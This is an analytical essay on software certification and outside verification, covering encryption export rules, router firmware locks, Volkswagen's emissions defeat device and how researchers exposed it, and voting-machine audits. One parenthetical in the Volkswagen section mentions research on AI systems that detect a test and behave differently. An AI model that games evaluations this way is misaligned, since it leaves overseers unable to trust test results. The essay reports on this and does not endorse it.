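The control on source code was the most direct obstacle for people who wanted to inspect encryption. Karn (1997), a message from the engineer Phil Karn to a cryptography mailing list, quotes the rules of December 1996. Under these rules, a printed book containing encryption source code could be exported freely, but the same code on a disk could not. The government also reserved the right to control printed code that a machine could scan. In 1994 the State Department had let Karn export Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing source code printed in it. BXA (2001), the official text published by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS), still contained the distinction between print and disk.

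The best-known use of this gap involved PGP, an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and federal investigators spent three years examining whether Zimmermann had broken the export laws before dropping the case in 1996. The next year, his company published the source code of PGP 5.0 as a set of books totaling thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the books, corrected the scanning errors and compiled an international edition with full-strength encryption.

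The printers had added a checksum, a short code computed from the text, to each line. If a volunteer's scan produced a different checksum, the line contained a mistake, much as a mismatched file hash indicates an error in a download.

Despite the rule, foreign readers could study PGP's design, and people abroad got a program that volunteers had built from source code anyone could buy. The volunteers spent many hours on dull work that a download would have made unnecessary. Researchers without a publisher were worse off, because they could describe an algorithm in a journal but needed a licence to put working code online for others to test.

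### Bernstein, Junger and the rule change of 2000

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it online, and he sued in 1995. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter containing such code but would need a licence for an electronic copy.

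Both cases depended on whether source code is speech or a tool. The government's position was that it controls encryption software because the software can encrypt, not because of any ideas it conveys, and BIS regulations still include this position. Bernstein and Junger replied that programmers read source code and use it to explain methods to one another, so a licence requirement restricted publication.

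In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one in Bernstein's favor. The majority objected that officials could refuse permission on vague grounds of national security, without a firm deadline or proper court review. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a device for controlling a computer. The decision never became settled law, because the court withdrew it that September to rehear the case before a larger panel.

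In January 2000, before any rehearing, the government changed the rules to let anyone export freely available encryption source code without a review, as long as they sent the government a copy or its internet address. That October, BXA (2000) extended the exception to programs compiled from such code. A different appeals court ruled in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent Junger's case back to a lower court to consider the new rules. A judge dismissed Bernstein's remaining claims in 2003, so neither case decided whether the old controls had been constitutional. The lawsuits were probably only one reason for the rule change, since Microsoft and other companies had been lobbying against the controls for years.

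The effect on open-source development was clear in Debian, which had kept its encryption packages in a separate archive outside the United States. In 2002 it began moving them into its main archive.

### Open-source encryption today

Public source code for encryption is now almost free of US export controls. Its developers had to notify the government by email until a rule that took effect on 29 March 2021 ended that duty in most cases, according to Goodwin's *Spring Cleaning* (2021). Developers must still notify BIS and a government reviewer at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the National Security Agency has its headquarters, if their code uses "non-standard cryptography". This roughly means methods that are secret or that no recognized standards body has adopted. They don't have to send another notice when they update code at the same internet address. BIS's guidance page, *Encryption items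 not subject to the EAR*, still describes the older, broader duty, so the regulation itself is the more reliable source.

A compiled program that anyone can download is also exempt if its source code qualifies. BIS added this exemption in 2011, and it is still in the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*. If the source is closed, the developer must first classify the program as a mass-market product.

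| What the developer distributes | Treatment under US rules |
|---|---|
| Public source code using standard encryption | Exempt, with no notice required |
| Public source code using non-standard encryption | Exempt after notice to the government |
| Free compiled program with qualifying public source | Exempt |
| Free compiled program with closed source | Exempt after classification as a mass-market product |
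| Retail product whose encryption users cannot easily change | No licence for most countries |
| Product whose encryption users can easily change | Classification request, a 30-day wait for many customers and regular sales reports |
| Product with an open slot for encryption | Classification request for favoured countries and a licence elsewhere |

The exemption gives developers only a modest reason to publish, because they can often classify a mass-market product themselves. (A US rule on AI model weights similarly exempted published weights, but the government never enforced the rule, and BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it.) The rules treat secret algorithms more strictly, even in products for sale, by requiring a company that uses non-standard cryptography to ask BIS for a classification. A smart-card maker, by contrast, can gain up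 to six points under the European scoring rules by keeping its design secret.

Companies that sell hardware benefit less from the exemption. BIS treats a product that contains open-source encryption as a new item and assesses it as a whole. The maker of the second USB drive could publish all of its source code, and people in most of the world could read, compile and test it. But the drive would still fail the mass-market note if its owners could easily load the code they had compiled onto it.

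## Radio and vehicle-emissions approval: rules against tampering

Radio transmitters and cars can harm people other than their owners. A misconfigured wireless device can interfere with an airport's weather radar, and a diesel engine without its exhaust filter pollutes the air for everyone nearby. Regulators therefore try to stop owners from changing the software that keeps these products within legal limits. They have stronger reasons for a modification ban than regulators of encryption do, and the ban has more force. The Wassenaar note on encryption only makes an unlocked product harder to export, but a manufacturer cannot legally sell a Wi-Fi router or a car in the United States without approval.

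### Weather radar and the 5 GHz rules

Some Wi-Fi equipment shares frequencies around 5.6 GHz with radars at about 45 American airports. These radars detect wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down a plane as it lands. To share the band, a device must use dynamic frequency selection (DFS), checking for radar pulses and switching channel when it detects one. From 2009, aviation officials reported interference at several airports. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, traced many cases to outdoor equipment that operators had reconfigured to transmit on the radar's frequencies without DFS. The FCC issued fines, many of them to small companies that provide internet access through rooftop antennas.

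In 2014 the FCC ruled that manufacturers of 5 GHz equipment must prevent others from reprogramming it to transmit outside its approved limits. The rule was about the radio and did not mention the rest of the software. A footnote in *U-NII Device Security*, the FCC's guidance for applicants, lists the relevant settings, such as frequency, power, antenna type, dynamic frequency selection (DFS) and the country code, which selects a country's limits.

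The March 2015 version of the guidance also asked manufacturers how they protected each device from "the installation of third-party firmware such as DD-WRT", according to an article reposted by the prpl Foundation (2015). DD-WRT replaces the software that comes with a router. Owners install it, or the similar OpenWrt, to get extra features or to keep receiving security fixes after the manufacturer stops issuing them. OpenWrt's source code is public, so a router running it is one of the few household devices whose owner can read the code, compile it and load the result.

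### A complete lock as the easy answer

On many routers, a single firmware file contains the radio driver and everything else, so blocking all outside software is cheaper than separating the two. In October 2015, the advocacy group CDT (2015) pointed out that the FCC had acknowledged this. The agency was then proposing similar security requirements for other radio equipment.

FCC officials said they had not meant to ban open-source firmware. In a later post, the FCC conceded that the question about DD-WRT had "prompted a fair bit of confusion", and it revised the guidance. In the new version, the FCC asks manufacturers whose devices accept third-party software how they keep the radios within their approved limits.

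The rule required only that nobody be able to make the radio exceed its limits, but manufacturers could still comply by locking the firmware completely. In *Software Security Requirements for U-NII Devices*, a filing under the revised guidance, one manufacturer wrote that its firmware was in protected flash memory that third parties could not access. If this is literally true, an outsider cannot copy the firmware to read it, let alone replace it.

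### The TP-Link settlement

In August 2016 the router maker TP-Link agreed to pay $200,000 because some of its routers could transmit with too much power on certain channels. Users could raise the power by changing the country code, as CommLawBlog's *Marketing Wi-Fi Gear with Changeable Country Code Draws $200,000 Penalty and More* (2016) explains. The setting was in TP-Link's own software, so blocking DD-WRT would not have prevented the violation.

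According to the settlement, as reported in Lunarsoft's *FCC forces TP-Link to support open source firmware on routers*, TP-Link had blocked third-party firmware anyway, including open-source projects, through updates meant to comply with the 5 GHz rules. The power violation was in a different band, at 2.4 GHz. To avoid further penalties, TP-Link agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers so that customers could install third-party firmware, and to look for ways to do this that kept 5 GHz radios secure.

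This is better evidence of causation than most cases offer. TP-Link's routers accepted outside firmware before the rule changed. The company then locked them and gave the rule as its reason in a legal document. TP-Link may have had other reasons to lock them, such as reducing support calls, but those reasons existed before 2015.

The 2015 policy still allowed open routers if a manufacturer was willing to do the extra engineering. Linksys announced in 2016 that its WRT routers would continue to accept outside firmware, because it could store the radio limits separately from the rest of the software. The digital-rights group EFF therefore overstated the damage when it described the policy as having locked open-source developers out of routers entirely.

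### An unused power in EU radio law

Article 3(3)(i) of the EU's Radio Equipment Directive of 2014 would require equipment to refuse new software until someone had demonstrated that the combination of equipment and software complied with the rules. This ban is potentially stricter than the FCC's rule, which applies to the radio's limits, because its wording could cover any software on the device.

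The word "combination" is the main difficulty for a volunteer project. If the project supports 500 router models and releases new firmware four times a year, it might have to demonstrate compliance 2,000 times a year. A manufacturer with ten models and one release a year would have to do so ten times. Lawmakers wrote in the directive's preamble that manufacturers should not abuse such checks to exclude independent software, but the preamble doesn't provide an easier way to comply.

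The requirement is not in force for any product. It applies only to categories of equipment that the European Commission names in a further legal act, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted one for point (i) as of December 2026. It did adopt one for points (d), (e) and (f), which concern networks, privacy and fraud, and those points have applied to certain equipment since 1 August 2025. The Commission has decided to repeal that act once the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, applies in full in December 2027. The Commission says this avoids subjecting equipment to two sets of cybersecurity requirements. The repeal does not remove point (i), so the Commission could still activate the ban on unapproved software.

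### How a car passes an emissions test

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new car model. In the EU, it needs type approval from one member state, and that approval is valid in the others. In both systems, a driver runs a test car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The American city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km.

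The pattern is public, so an independent laboratory can repeat the test and every manufacturer faces the same one. But publishing the pattern also lets a manufacturer program the engine for exactly those conditions.

Lawmakers also worried that owners would tamper with their cars' emission controls. The US Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly remove or disable an emission control. EU type-approval rules require manufacturers to include features that deter changes they haven't authorized to the computer controlling emissions, but neither those rules nor the US act requires the code to be secret.

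American applicants must also tell the EPA about any feature that weakens the emission controls in some conditions, and justify it. Such a feature is a "defeat device" if it does this in normal driving without a valid reason, such as protecting the engine from damage. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) notes that Volkswagen left such features out of its applications. The EPA depended on the applicant's honesty, because the laboratory test doesn't reveal what a manufacturer has left out.

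### How Volkswagen's software recognized the test

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog. The methods for reducing them have drawbacks. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the exhaust filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles of normal use instead of the required 120,000. Larger diesels often inject a urea solution into the exhaust instead, but the tank has to be refilled regularly.

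*How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs how Volkswagen avoided these costs. The engine's computer contained a function labelled the "acoustic condition", which suggested that it dealt with noise. When the engine started, the function turned on the clean mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within set ranges, as they usually were. The software then checked for signs that the car was not being tested, mainly by comparing the distance it had covered with the time since it started moving.

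For each known test, the software stored upper and lower limits on the distance a car could have covered at each moment. In the American city test, a car has covered about 5.8 km after 505 seconds. If a car had covered 10 km by then, the software ruled out that test, though the distance might still fit the highway test. Once it had ruled out every stored test, it switched to the dirtier mode. Staying in the clean mode on the road did Volkswagen little harm, but switching to the dirtier mode during a test could have exposed the fraud.

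The function grew more elaborate over time, from checking no driving patterns in early versions to checking as many as ten in later ones. Four versions of the Passat's firmware also checked the steering wheel for some patterns. All four apparently date from 3 December 2014, when California's air regulator was already investigating. Turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second ruled out a test, because a car on rollers doesn't need steering.

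### Three diesels on American roads

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, started the investigation that exposed Volkswagen without looking for fraud. European diesels were emitting more NOx on the road than in the laboratory. The ICCT hoped that diesels sold under stricter American limits would be clean, so that it could show European lawmakers what was possible, according to slides by Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the West Virginia University team it hired. The contract was worth about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

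Between March and May 2013, the team tested three cars, two from Volkswagen and one from BMW, using portable instruments that measured the exhaust as the cars drove. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California that covered a range of driving conditions. One car was also driven nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. Two of the cars went through the standard laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

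*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) gives the full results. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and the other 5 to 20 times (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015). The limit was 0.07 grams per mile, so the worse car emitted roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit, which made it hard to blame the routes or the instruments for the Volkswagens' results.

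High emissions could have had an innocent cause, and Volkswagen told regulators that technical problems were responsible. It announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulator retested repaired cars and found that their emissions were still too high. The regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's diesels for the 2016 model year until Volkswagen explained the high emissions. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the team submitted its report, Volkswagen engineers admitted using a defeat device. The EPA made the case public on 18 September.

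Outsiders discovered the problem by testing commercially available cars on public roads. They didn't need permission from Volkswagen or the EPA, or access to the code. But certification also helped, because regulators, unlike a university, could stop Volkswagen from selling its next models by withholding approval. This power led Volkswagen to confess.

### Reading the firmware

Once people knew what to look for, they found it quickly. In December 2015 the engineer Felix Domke presented *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate*. He had bought an engine computer similar to the one in his own car on eBay for about €150, copied its firmware and traced the code that controlled the urea injection. The engine injected an acceptable amount while the car followed the European test pattern and much less as soon as the car deviated from that pattern. He has since analyzed many more vehicles, according to *10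 years of Dieselgate*, CCC's announcement of a 2025 talk.

To find out how widespread the function was, Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches firmware for code that checks whether a distance lies between two stored curves, then compares the curves with official tests. They ran it on 963 firmware files and completed the analysis for 924. It found a potential defeat device in 406 of these, of which 333 had at least one driving pattern switched on. Analyzing a file took less than two minutes on average, at least a hundred times faster than a laboratory test. The files were not a random sample, so the results do not show what share of Volkswagen's cars had the device.

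Many of these files came from Volkswagen's own website for repair shops. Others came from hobbyists who retune engines, and who also had copies of internal documents from Bosch, the supplier of the engine computer. One of these documents, dated 2009, has a complete diagram of the acoustic condition on page 3,102 of 8,771. The evidence was therefore circulating among hobbyists years before the scandal, but access to it was of limited use because they were looking for more power and had no reason to investigate a setting that seemed to be about noise.

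The search program also has a blind spot, since it recognizes only devices that work like Volkswagen's. In a Fiat 500X, Contag and colleagues found a different one based on a timer. Emissions tests are short, so a manufacturer can simply keep the engine clean for as long as a test usually lasts. (*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) applies the same term to AI systems that detect a test and behave differently.)

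### The EPA's letter against an exemption

While Volkswagen was still denying the fraud, the US Copyright Office was considering whether to let people break the digital locks on vehicle software, in the same proceeding that led to the exemptions for medical devices. One proposal covered repair and modification, and another covered safety and security research. The Office lists a letter from the EPA about both proposals, dated 17 July 2015, nine weeks before the EPA accused Volkswagen.

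Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM* quotes the letter. The EPA was already acting against companies that sold equipment for disabling emission software, and it argued that it could do so more effectively if breaking the locks remained illegal. It also doubted that owners needed an exemption, because manufacturers already had to provide access for lawful diagnosis and repair.

The Librarian of Congress granted both exemptions that October but delayed them a year so that other agencies could prepare. According to the Federal Register (2015), owners could break the locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify their vehicles, but could not hire someone else to do it. Researchers could examine software in good faith in a controlled setting. Neither exemption covered acts that broke other laws, so disabling emission controls stayed illegal. The Librarian has since renewed and widened both.

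EFF, which had asked for the exemptions, claimed after the scandal that copyright law had shielded Volkswagen's code from watchdogs. This is possible, because the law made research riskier, but it is hard to prove, because nobody can count the projects it deterred. However, no researcher appears to have come forward to say they suspected Volkswagen and gave up for legal reasons. Engineers in Germany, who were not subject to US copyright law, did not find the device before 2015 either.

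Manufacturers had many other reasons to lock the code. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2015), they told the Office that modified software could make cars unsafe, complicate disputes about who caused an accident, and give people free access to paid services. They probably also wanted to keep their engine settings from competitors, and Volkswagen was hiding a crime. The rules against tampering probably added little to the secrecy, but they gave manufacturers a respectable argument for it, which the EPA repeated on their behalf.

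Readable code would have been most useful after the road tests. The measurements showed that the cars polluted too much but didn't explain why, and Volkswagen used that uncertainty to delay for more than a year. An independent expert with the firmware and Bosch's documents could have tested Volkswagen's excuses much sooner.

### The harm from modified devices

The EPA's concern about tampering was justified. In 2020 it estimated that owners had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade, and that these trucks would emit about 570,000 tons of extra NOx over their lifetimes. Volkswagen sold a similar number of diesels with defeat devices in the United States. A single cheap, misconfigured transmitter near an airport can also do disproportionate harm.

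But the truck owners removed their emissions controls while the locks were in place and breaking them was generally illegal. Companies sold them ready-made kits, so the owners did not need to understand the software. The locks were a bigger obstacle to a researcher with a modest budget and a university lawyer than to these owners. The EPA can prosecute the kit sellers under the Clean Air Act, even if copyright law allows breaking the locks.

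### Code that people can read but not change

The EPA's letter opposed both researching and modifying vehicle software, but the two carry different risks. Copying an engine's firmware and studying it on a laptop produces no NOx. A manufacturer can publish its code and still prevent changes by making the device run only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. It can also lock only the settings that matter to the regulator.

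| Design | Outsiders can read the code | Owners can install their own software | Owners can exceed the approved limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted code, whole device locked | No | No | Only by breaking the lock |
| Published code, whole device locked | Yes | No | Only by breaking the lock |
| Published code, only the regulated function locked | Yes | Yes, for everything else | Only by breaking the lock |
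| Published code, no lock | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first three designs give the regulator much the same protection, provided the lock does not depend on keeping the code secret, but they differ greatly in what outsiders can check. With a whole-device lock, an outsider still needs a way to confirm that the device runs the published code, such as a reproducible build and permission to copy the installed file.

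The narrow lock works well for a router. The radio needs a few fixed limits, which the manufacturer can keep in a separate chip or memory area, as Linksys did, while the owner replaces the rest of the software. The extra hardware or engineering costs money, which matters for a cheap product.

An engine's settings are harder to divide into locked and unlocked ones. The same fuel and air settings determine power, fuel consumption and emissions, so a lock on emissions would cover most of what owners want to change. Publishing the code and locking the whole engine computer would be more realistic. Regulators could require this without making tampering much easier, since the people who sell tampering kits already trade the manufacturers' internal documents. Manufacturers would object that competitors could copy their work, which is a reasonable objection to publishing everything but a weaker one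 to giving independent laboratories access.

### What road tests changed in Europe

The EU was already planning road tests before the Volkswagen emissions scandal. ICCT (2014) compiled data from 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips and 6,400 km, and found that on average they emitted about seven times the EU's NOx limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. The scandal made it much harder for manufacturers to argue for weaker rules or further delay.

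Since September 2017, a new car model has had to pass a test on public roads as well as in the laboratory. The car carries portable instruments, like those used in California, for 90 to 120 minutes of city, country and motorway driving. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times the laboratory NOx limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, partly because portable instruments are less precise. They later cut this to 1.43 times, and then to 1.1 times for new models from September 2023. Roadside measurements have found far less NOx from diesels approved under these tests than from the diesels the ICCT studied in 2014.

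A variable test is harder to cheat because the software cannot recognize it by comparing the drive with one stored pattern. *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) reports driving a diesel car through the old European test, then through a version in which the speed varied from the official pattern by less than 14 km/h. In the second test, the car emitted about 3.24 times as much NOx, an increase of 404 milligrams per kilometre. The researchers found this without reading any code, but the result alone could not show whether the manufacturer had intended it.

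Road tests also have limits, because the rules restrict temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer could still weaken emissions controls outside those ranges. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) notes that speed and acceleration determine whether a trip counts as a valid test, and an engine computer measures both.

The EU has also opened up the testing of cars more than the inspection of their software. Accredited independent laboratories can now run official checks on cars already in use, and the Commission can order its own tests and fine manufacturers. Since 2016, manufacturers have had to give approval authorities a detailed description of any software that changes how the emission controls work, but the regulation that introduced this duty requires the authorities to keep the description strictly confidential.

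## Voting machines, where certification came to require verifiability

People can check a voting machine's result by counting paper ballots by hand, much as a road test can show that a diesel car pollutes too much without anyone reading its code. The newest American standard for voting machines requires manufacturers to make such a check possible. Earlier certification mostly tied machines to one tested version, as FIPS 140 does with cryptographic modules.

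### Windows 7 in the election office

Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) certifies voting systems against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Federal law doesn't require states to buy certified systems, but some state laws do. Private laboratories accredited by the EAC test the systems. According to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), a new system can go through 6,000 to 8,000 tests, and the manufacturer typically pays the laboratory about $1 million.

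The laboratory also tests the office computers on which officials lay out ballots and add up results, including their operating system. In July 2019, the Associated Press reported in *New Election Systems Use Vulnerable Software* that the vast majority of the country's 10,000 election jurisdictions used Windows 7 or something older on these computers. Microsoft was due to stop issuing free security fixes for Windows 7 in January 2020, less than ten months before a presidential election. Windows 10 had been out since 2015, but ES&S, the largest vendor, and its competitor Hart had no certified system that ran on it, and a new certification often took at least a year and cost a six-figure sum. Many of the new systems that Pennsylvania's counties were buying to protect the 2020 election from hackers ran on the old software.

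The deadline was manageable. Microsoft offered paid updates through 2023. The South Carolina State Election Commission's *SEC Statement on New Voting System Software Updates* (2019) predicted that the state would have a Windows 10 version for every election in 2020. ES&S had promised one by the fall, and the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) lists a new ES&S system as certified on 24 September 2019. States then had to approve the new version, and counties had to install it. Even a Windows 7 patch could need testing first, because it changed the configuration the laboratory had examined.

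The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has a shorter procedure for minor, or "de minimis", changes. It covered only hardware until November 2019, four months after the Associated Press story, when the agency extended it to small software changes that a laboratory can review quickly. In December 2025, for example, the EAC approved a change order that let Hart replace a display, a backup power supply and a network switch. The EAC now limits how systems certified under the old standard can be changed, but it still allows security updates and bug fixes, according to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Many states also do their own review, which can take weeks or months.

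### What a matching hash proves

Before the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) issues a certificate, the manufacturer must produce a "trusted build", a copy of the software compiled under controlled conditions, together with its hash. After its system passed the laboratory's tests, the non-profit manufacturer VotingWorks also had to deposit the software in an approved repository and give election officials a tool for identifying the certified system, according to the EAC's *Approval of VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Test Report* (2026). A county can use such a tool to check that its machines run the certified version.

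A matching hash shows only that the software is the certified version. If the laboratory missed a flaw, every machine has that flaw and every hash still matches. The check is also unreliable if a voting machine hashes its own software, because a corrupted version can display the expected hash. A German voter raised this objection to his country's machines, whose own software calculated the checksums. A technician could remove the memory chip and read it on a separate computer, but few voters could understand that procedure or carry it out.

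### The German judgment of 2009

In Germany's 2005 federal election, about two million people voted on machines from the Dutch company Nedap. The machines stored votes only in electronic memory and printed the totals at the end of the day. Germany's national metrology institute had examined samples, and the Interior Ministry had approved the design. The manufacturer declared that each machine was identical to the approved sample. The ministry refused to publish the test reports because Nedap considered them trade secrets.

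Two voters challenged the election. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court about a 2006 examination of a similar Dutch model. Someone with brief training could swap the chip containing the software in under five minutes, and the new software could give a party a preset share of the vote without being detected in a test election.

In the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the judges ruled that the use of the machines had been unconstitutional. They did not decide whether the machines met the technical rules or whether the institute had examined them properly. Their argument has six steps:

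1. Voters transfer power to parliament through elections, and the transfer is legitimate only if they can satisfy themselves that it was done correctly.
2. All essential steps of an election must therefore be open to public checking, unless another constitutional interest justifies an exception.
3. Elections are the concern of all citizens, so each citizen must be able to check the essential steps reliably and without expert knowledge.
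4. Nobody can watch software count votes, and one error or act of tampering can affect every machine that runs it. Fraud with paper ballots takes more effort and is more likely to be discovered.
5. Official testing and approval cannot make up for this. They happen long before the election, only specialists can evaluate them, and they do not let citizens check the vote for themselves.
6. No other constitutional interest justified an exception for these machines.

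The judges concluded that votes must not exist only in electronic memory. The ordinance on voting machines was unconstitutional because it did not require that citizens be able to check the result.

Under this reasoning, even a perfect certifier could not replace public checking. The judges also wrote that publishing the code or the test reports would not contribute much, and a voter who had read every line of the code would still not know whether the machine had recorded her vote correctly.

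The government argued that machines prevent spoiled ballots and counting errors. The judges replied that a machine could do this while also keeping a separate record that voters can check. They accepted postal voting, which the public cannot fully observe, because it lets more people vote. The Interior Ministry also argued that public checking was only one safeguard among several, and that people could tamper with a paper record too. That is true, but a voter can read a paper slip before it goes into the box, and an observer can watch the box.

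The third step is the easiest to dispute, because people trust experts with their lives whenever they board a plane, and it isn't obvious why counting votes should be different. The best reason for treating it differently is that an election decides whether the government stays in power, and the ministry that approved the machines was part of that government. This reason does not apply to pacemakers or bank cards, so the judgment is not a general argument against relying on certification.

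The court let the 2005 result stand because nothing suggested that the machines had malfunctioned. It also did not rule out machines that print a record for the voter to check, or scanners that count paper ballots. But the National Democratic Institute's *The Constitutionality of Electronic Voting in Germany* says the decision effectively ended electronic voting there, and that no one has moved to introduce compliant machines.

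### Software independence

Three years before the judgment, Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, proposed a technical requirement with a similar aim. They call a voting system software-independent if any wrong outcome caused by an unnoticed fault or alteration in its software can be detected. A system can meet this requirement even if its software contains flaws that nobody has found.

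Suppose a bug moves 200 votes from Adams to Baker and makes Baker the winner. A hand count will reveal the mistake if voters marked paper ballots that a scanner counted, but a recount will give the same wrong totals if they used a touchscreen that stored votes only in memory. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, classifies optical scanning and some cryptographic systems as software-independent. The cryptographic systems let voters check mathematically that the count includes their votes, but most people would have to trust an expert's explanation of the mathematics. It is therefore unclear whether such a system would satisfy the German court, which did not decide if methods other than a visible record could be acceptable.

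The idea was already in an August 2007 draft of new American guidelines, according to NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group*, but it did not become a requirement until the EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021. The ninth principle of VVSG 2.0 is that voting systems should be "auditable and enable evidence-based elections". Under the detailed requirements for that principle, a system must be software-independent, using either paper records or a cryptographic method.

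In *Election integrity requires free software*, Kooyman (2026) reads the principle as a call for public source code. But a manufacturer can satisfy the principle with secret code, as Hart has. VVSG 2.0 makes an election's result checkable without making the software checkable.

### Auditing a ten-point win

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check the reported winner by examining a random sample of paper ballots. They keep adding to the sample until they have strong evidence for that winner or have counted every ballot by hand, which is rarely necessary. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the wrong winner.

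In 2012 Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published a method called BRAVO. Suppose the machines report that Adams beat Baker by 55 percent to 45, a margin of 10 points, and officials choose a risk limit of 5 percent. The auditors start with a score *T* of 1 and draw paper ballots at random. For each Adams vote, they multiply *T* by 0.55/0.5, or 1.1. For each Baker vote, they multiply it by 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. They can confirm Adams's win once

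*T* ≥ 1/0.05 = 20

The table shows how *T* might develop.

| Ballots drawn | Adams | Baker | *T* | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 1.7 | Continue |
| 300 | 165 | 135 | 4.5 | Continue |
| 600 | 330 | 270 | 20.2 | Confirm Adams |
| 600, if the sample is closer | 315 | 285 | 1.0 | Continue |

In the last row, Adams leads by 30 votes, but the auditors have gained no evidence for the reported result, because the sample would be about as likely in a tie as in a ten-point win.

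A threshold of 20 means the audit will confirm a wrong result at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the software did. If the election was really a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise *T* by 10 percent or lower it by 10 percent, so *T* behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. If Adams actually lost, the chance that *T* reaches 20 is smaller.

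If the reported shares are correct, the auditors need about 608 ballots on average. This number doesn't depend on how many people voted, but it rises steeply as the margin shrinks, and a one-point win would take about 60,000 ballots. Some machines also keep a record of each ballot that auditors can compare with the paper original. With these records, auditors can confirm a ten-point win with about 65 ballots if they find no errors.

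### Slow adoption, and what the standard cannot require

The first certificate under VVSG 2.0 went to Hart's Verity Vanguard 1.0 in July 2025, more than four years after the standard was adopted. In October 2026, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems certified to the standard. Two were versions of Hart's Verity Vanguard, and Smartmatic and VotingWorks had one system each. ES&S had submitted two systems, but its customers were still using ones certified under the 2005 standard.

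Few voters have used the new systems so far. Hart InterCivic's *Virginia and Hart Celebrate a New VVSG 2.0 Chapter with Verity Vanguard* named six Virginia jurisdictions that would first use Vanguard in November 2026. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission expects jurisdictions to replace just over half the country's voting equipment by 2032, though not always with systems certified to VVSG 2.0. It estimates that replacing all the equipment in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. Some state laws still name an older version of the standard, which could make it illegal to buy the newer systems.

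In September, VotingWorks (2026) announced that its system was the first open-source voting system to receive federal certification. The EAC's process therefore does not require code to be secret, but it still restricts changes. Levine (2025) reports in *Can publicly viewable software code help restore faith in voting machines?* that anyone can review the code, but the company must send changes back to the EAC before its customers can have them. OpenSSL's developers faced the same difficulty with their validated module.

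The slow adoption of VVSG 2.0 is less serious than it looks because most Americans already vote on paper, and officials can audit those ballots even if the scanner has an old certificate. Places that still use touchscreens without a paper record have no ballots to audit. They would benefit most from new equipment, but it would not need a VVSG 2.0 certificate to produce ballots that people can count.

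A bigger limitation is that VVSG 2.0 applies to manufacturers. It can require equipment that makes an audit possible, but state law determines whether officials carry one out. Many states check a fixed share of precincts or machines instead, which may be far too few in a close race.

The paper ballots also have to be trustworthy. If someone replaces ballots in storage, an audit may confirm the wrong winner, so officials must be able to account for them from the polling place onwards. Ballot-marking devices, touchscreens that print the voter's choices, are another weak point. In a mock election that University of Michigan researchers described in 2020, the machines changed one vote on each printed ballot. Without a reminder to check their ballots, only 6.6 percent of participants reported the error to a poll worker. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, although some voters with disabilities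 need a machine to vote privately.

The certifier's position can also change. According to Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*, President Trump fired the EAC's commissioners in July 2026, but the agency has kept up much of its core work. Voters who no longer trust the EAC can still watch a hand count.

### A result that people can count again

Voting with paper ballots is the only case here in which outsiders can recount the result without trusting the certified machine. A voter who marks a paper ballot creates the evidence before any software handles it, and the ballot remains available if someone disputes the result. A cryptographic module that leaks a key may leave no trace of the leak. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen also measured exhaust independently of the car's software, but each test covered a single trip, and nobody can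 measure the exhaust from past driving.

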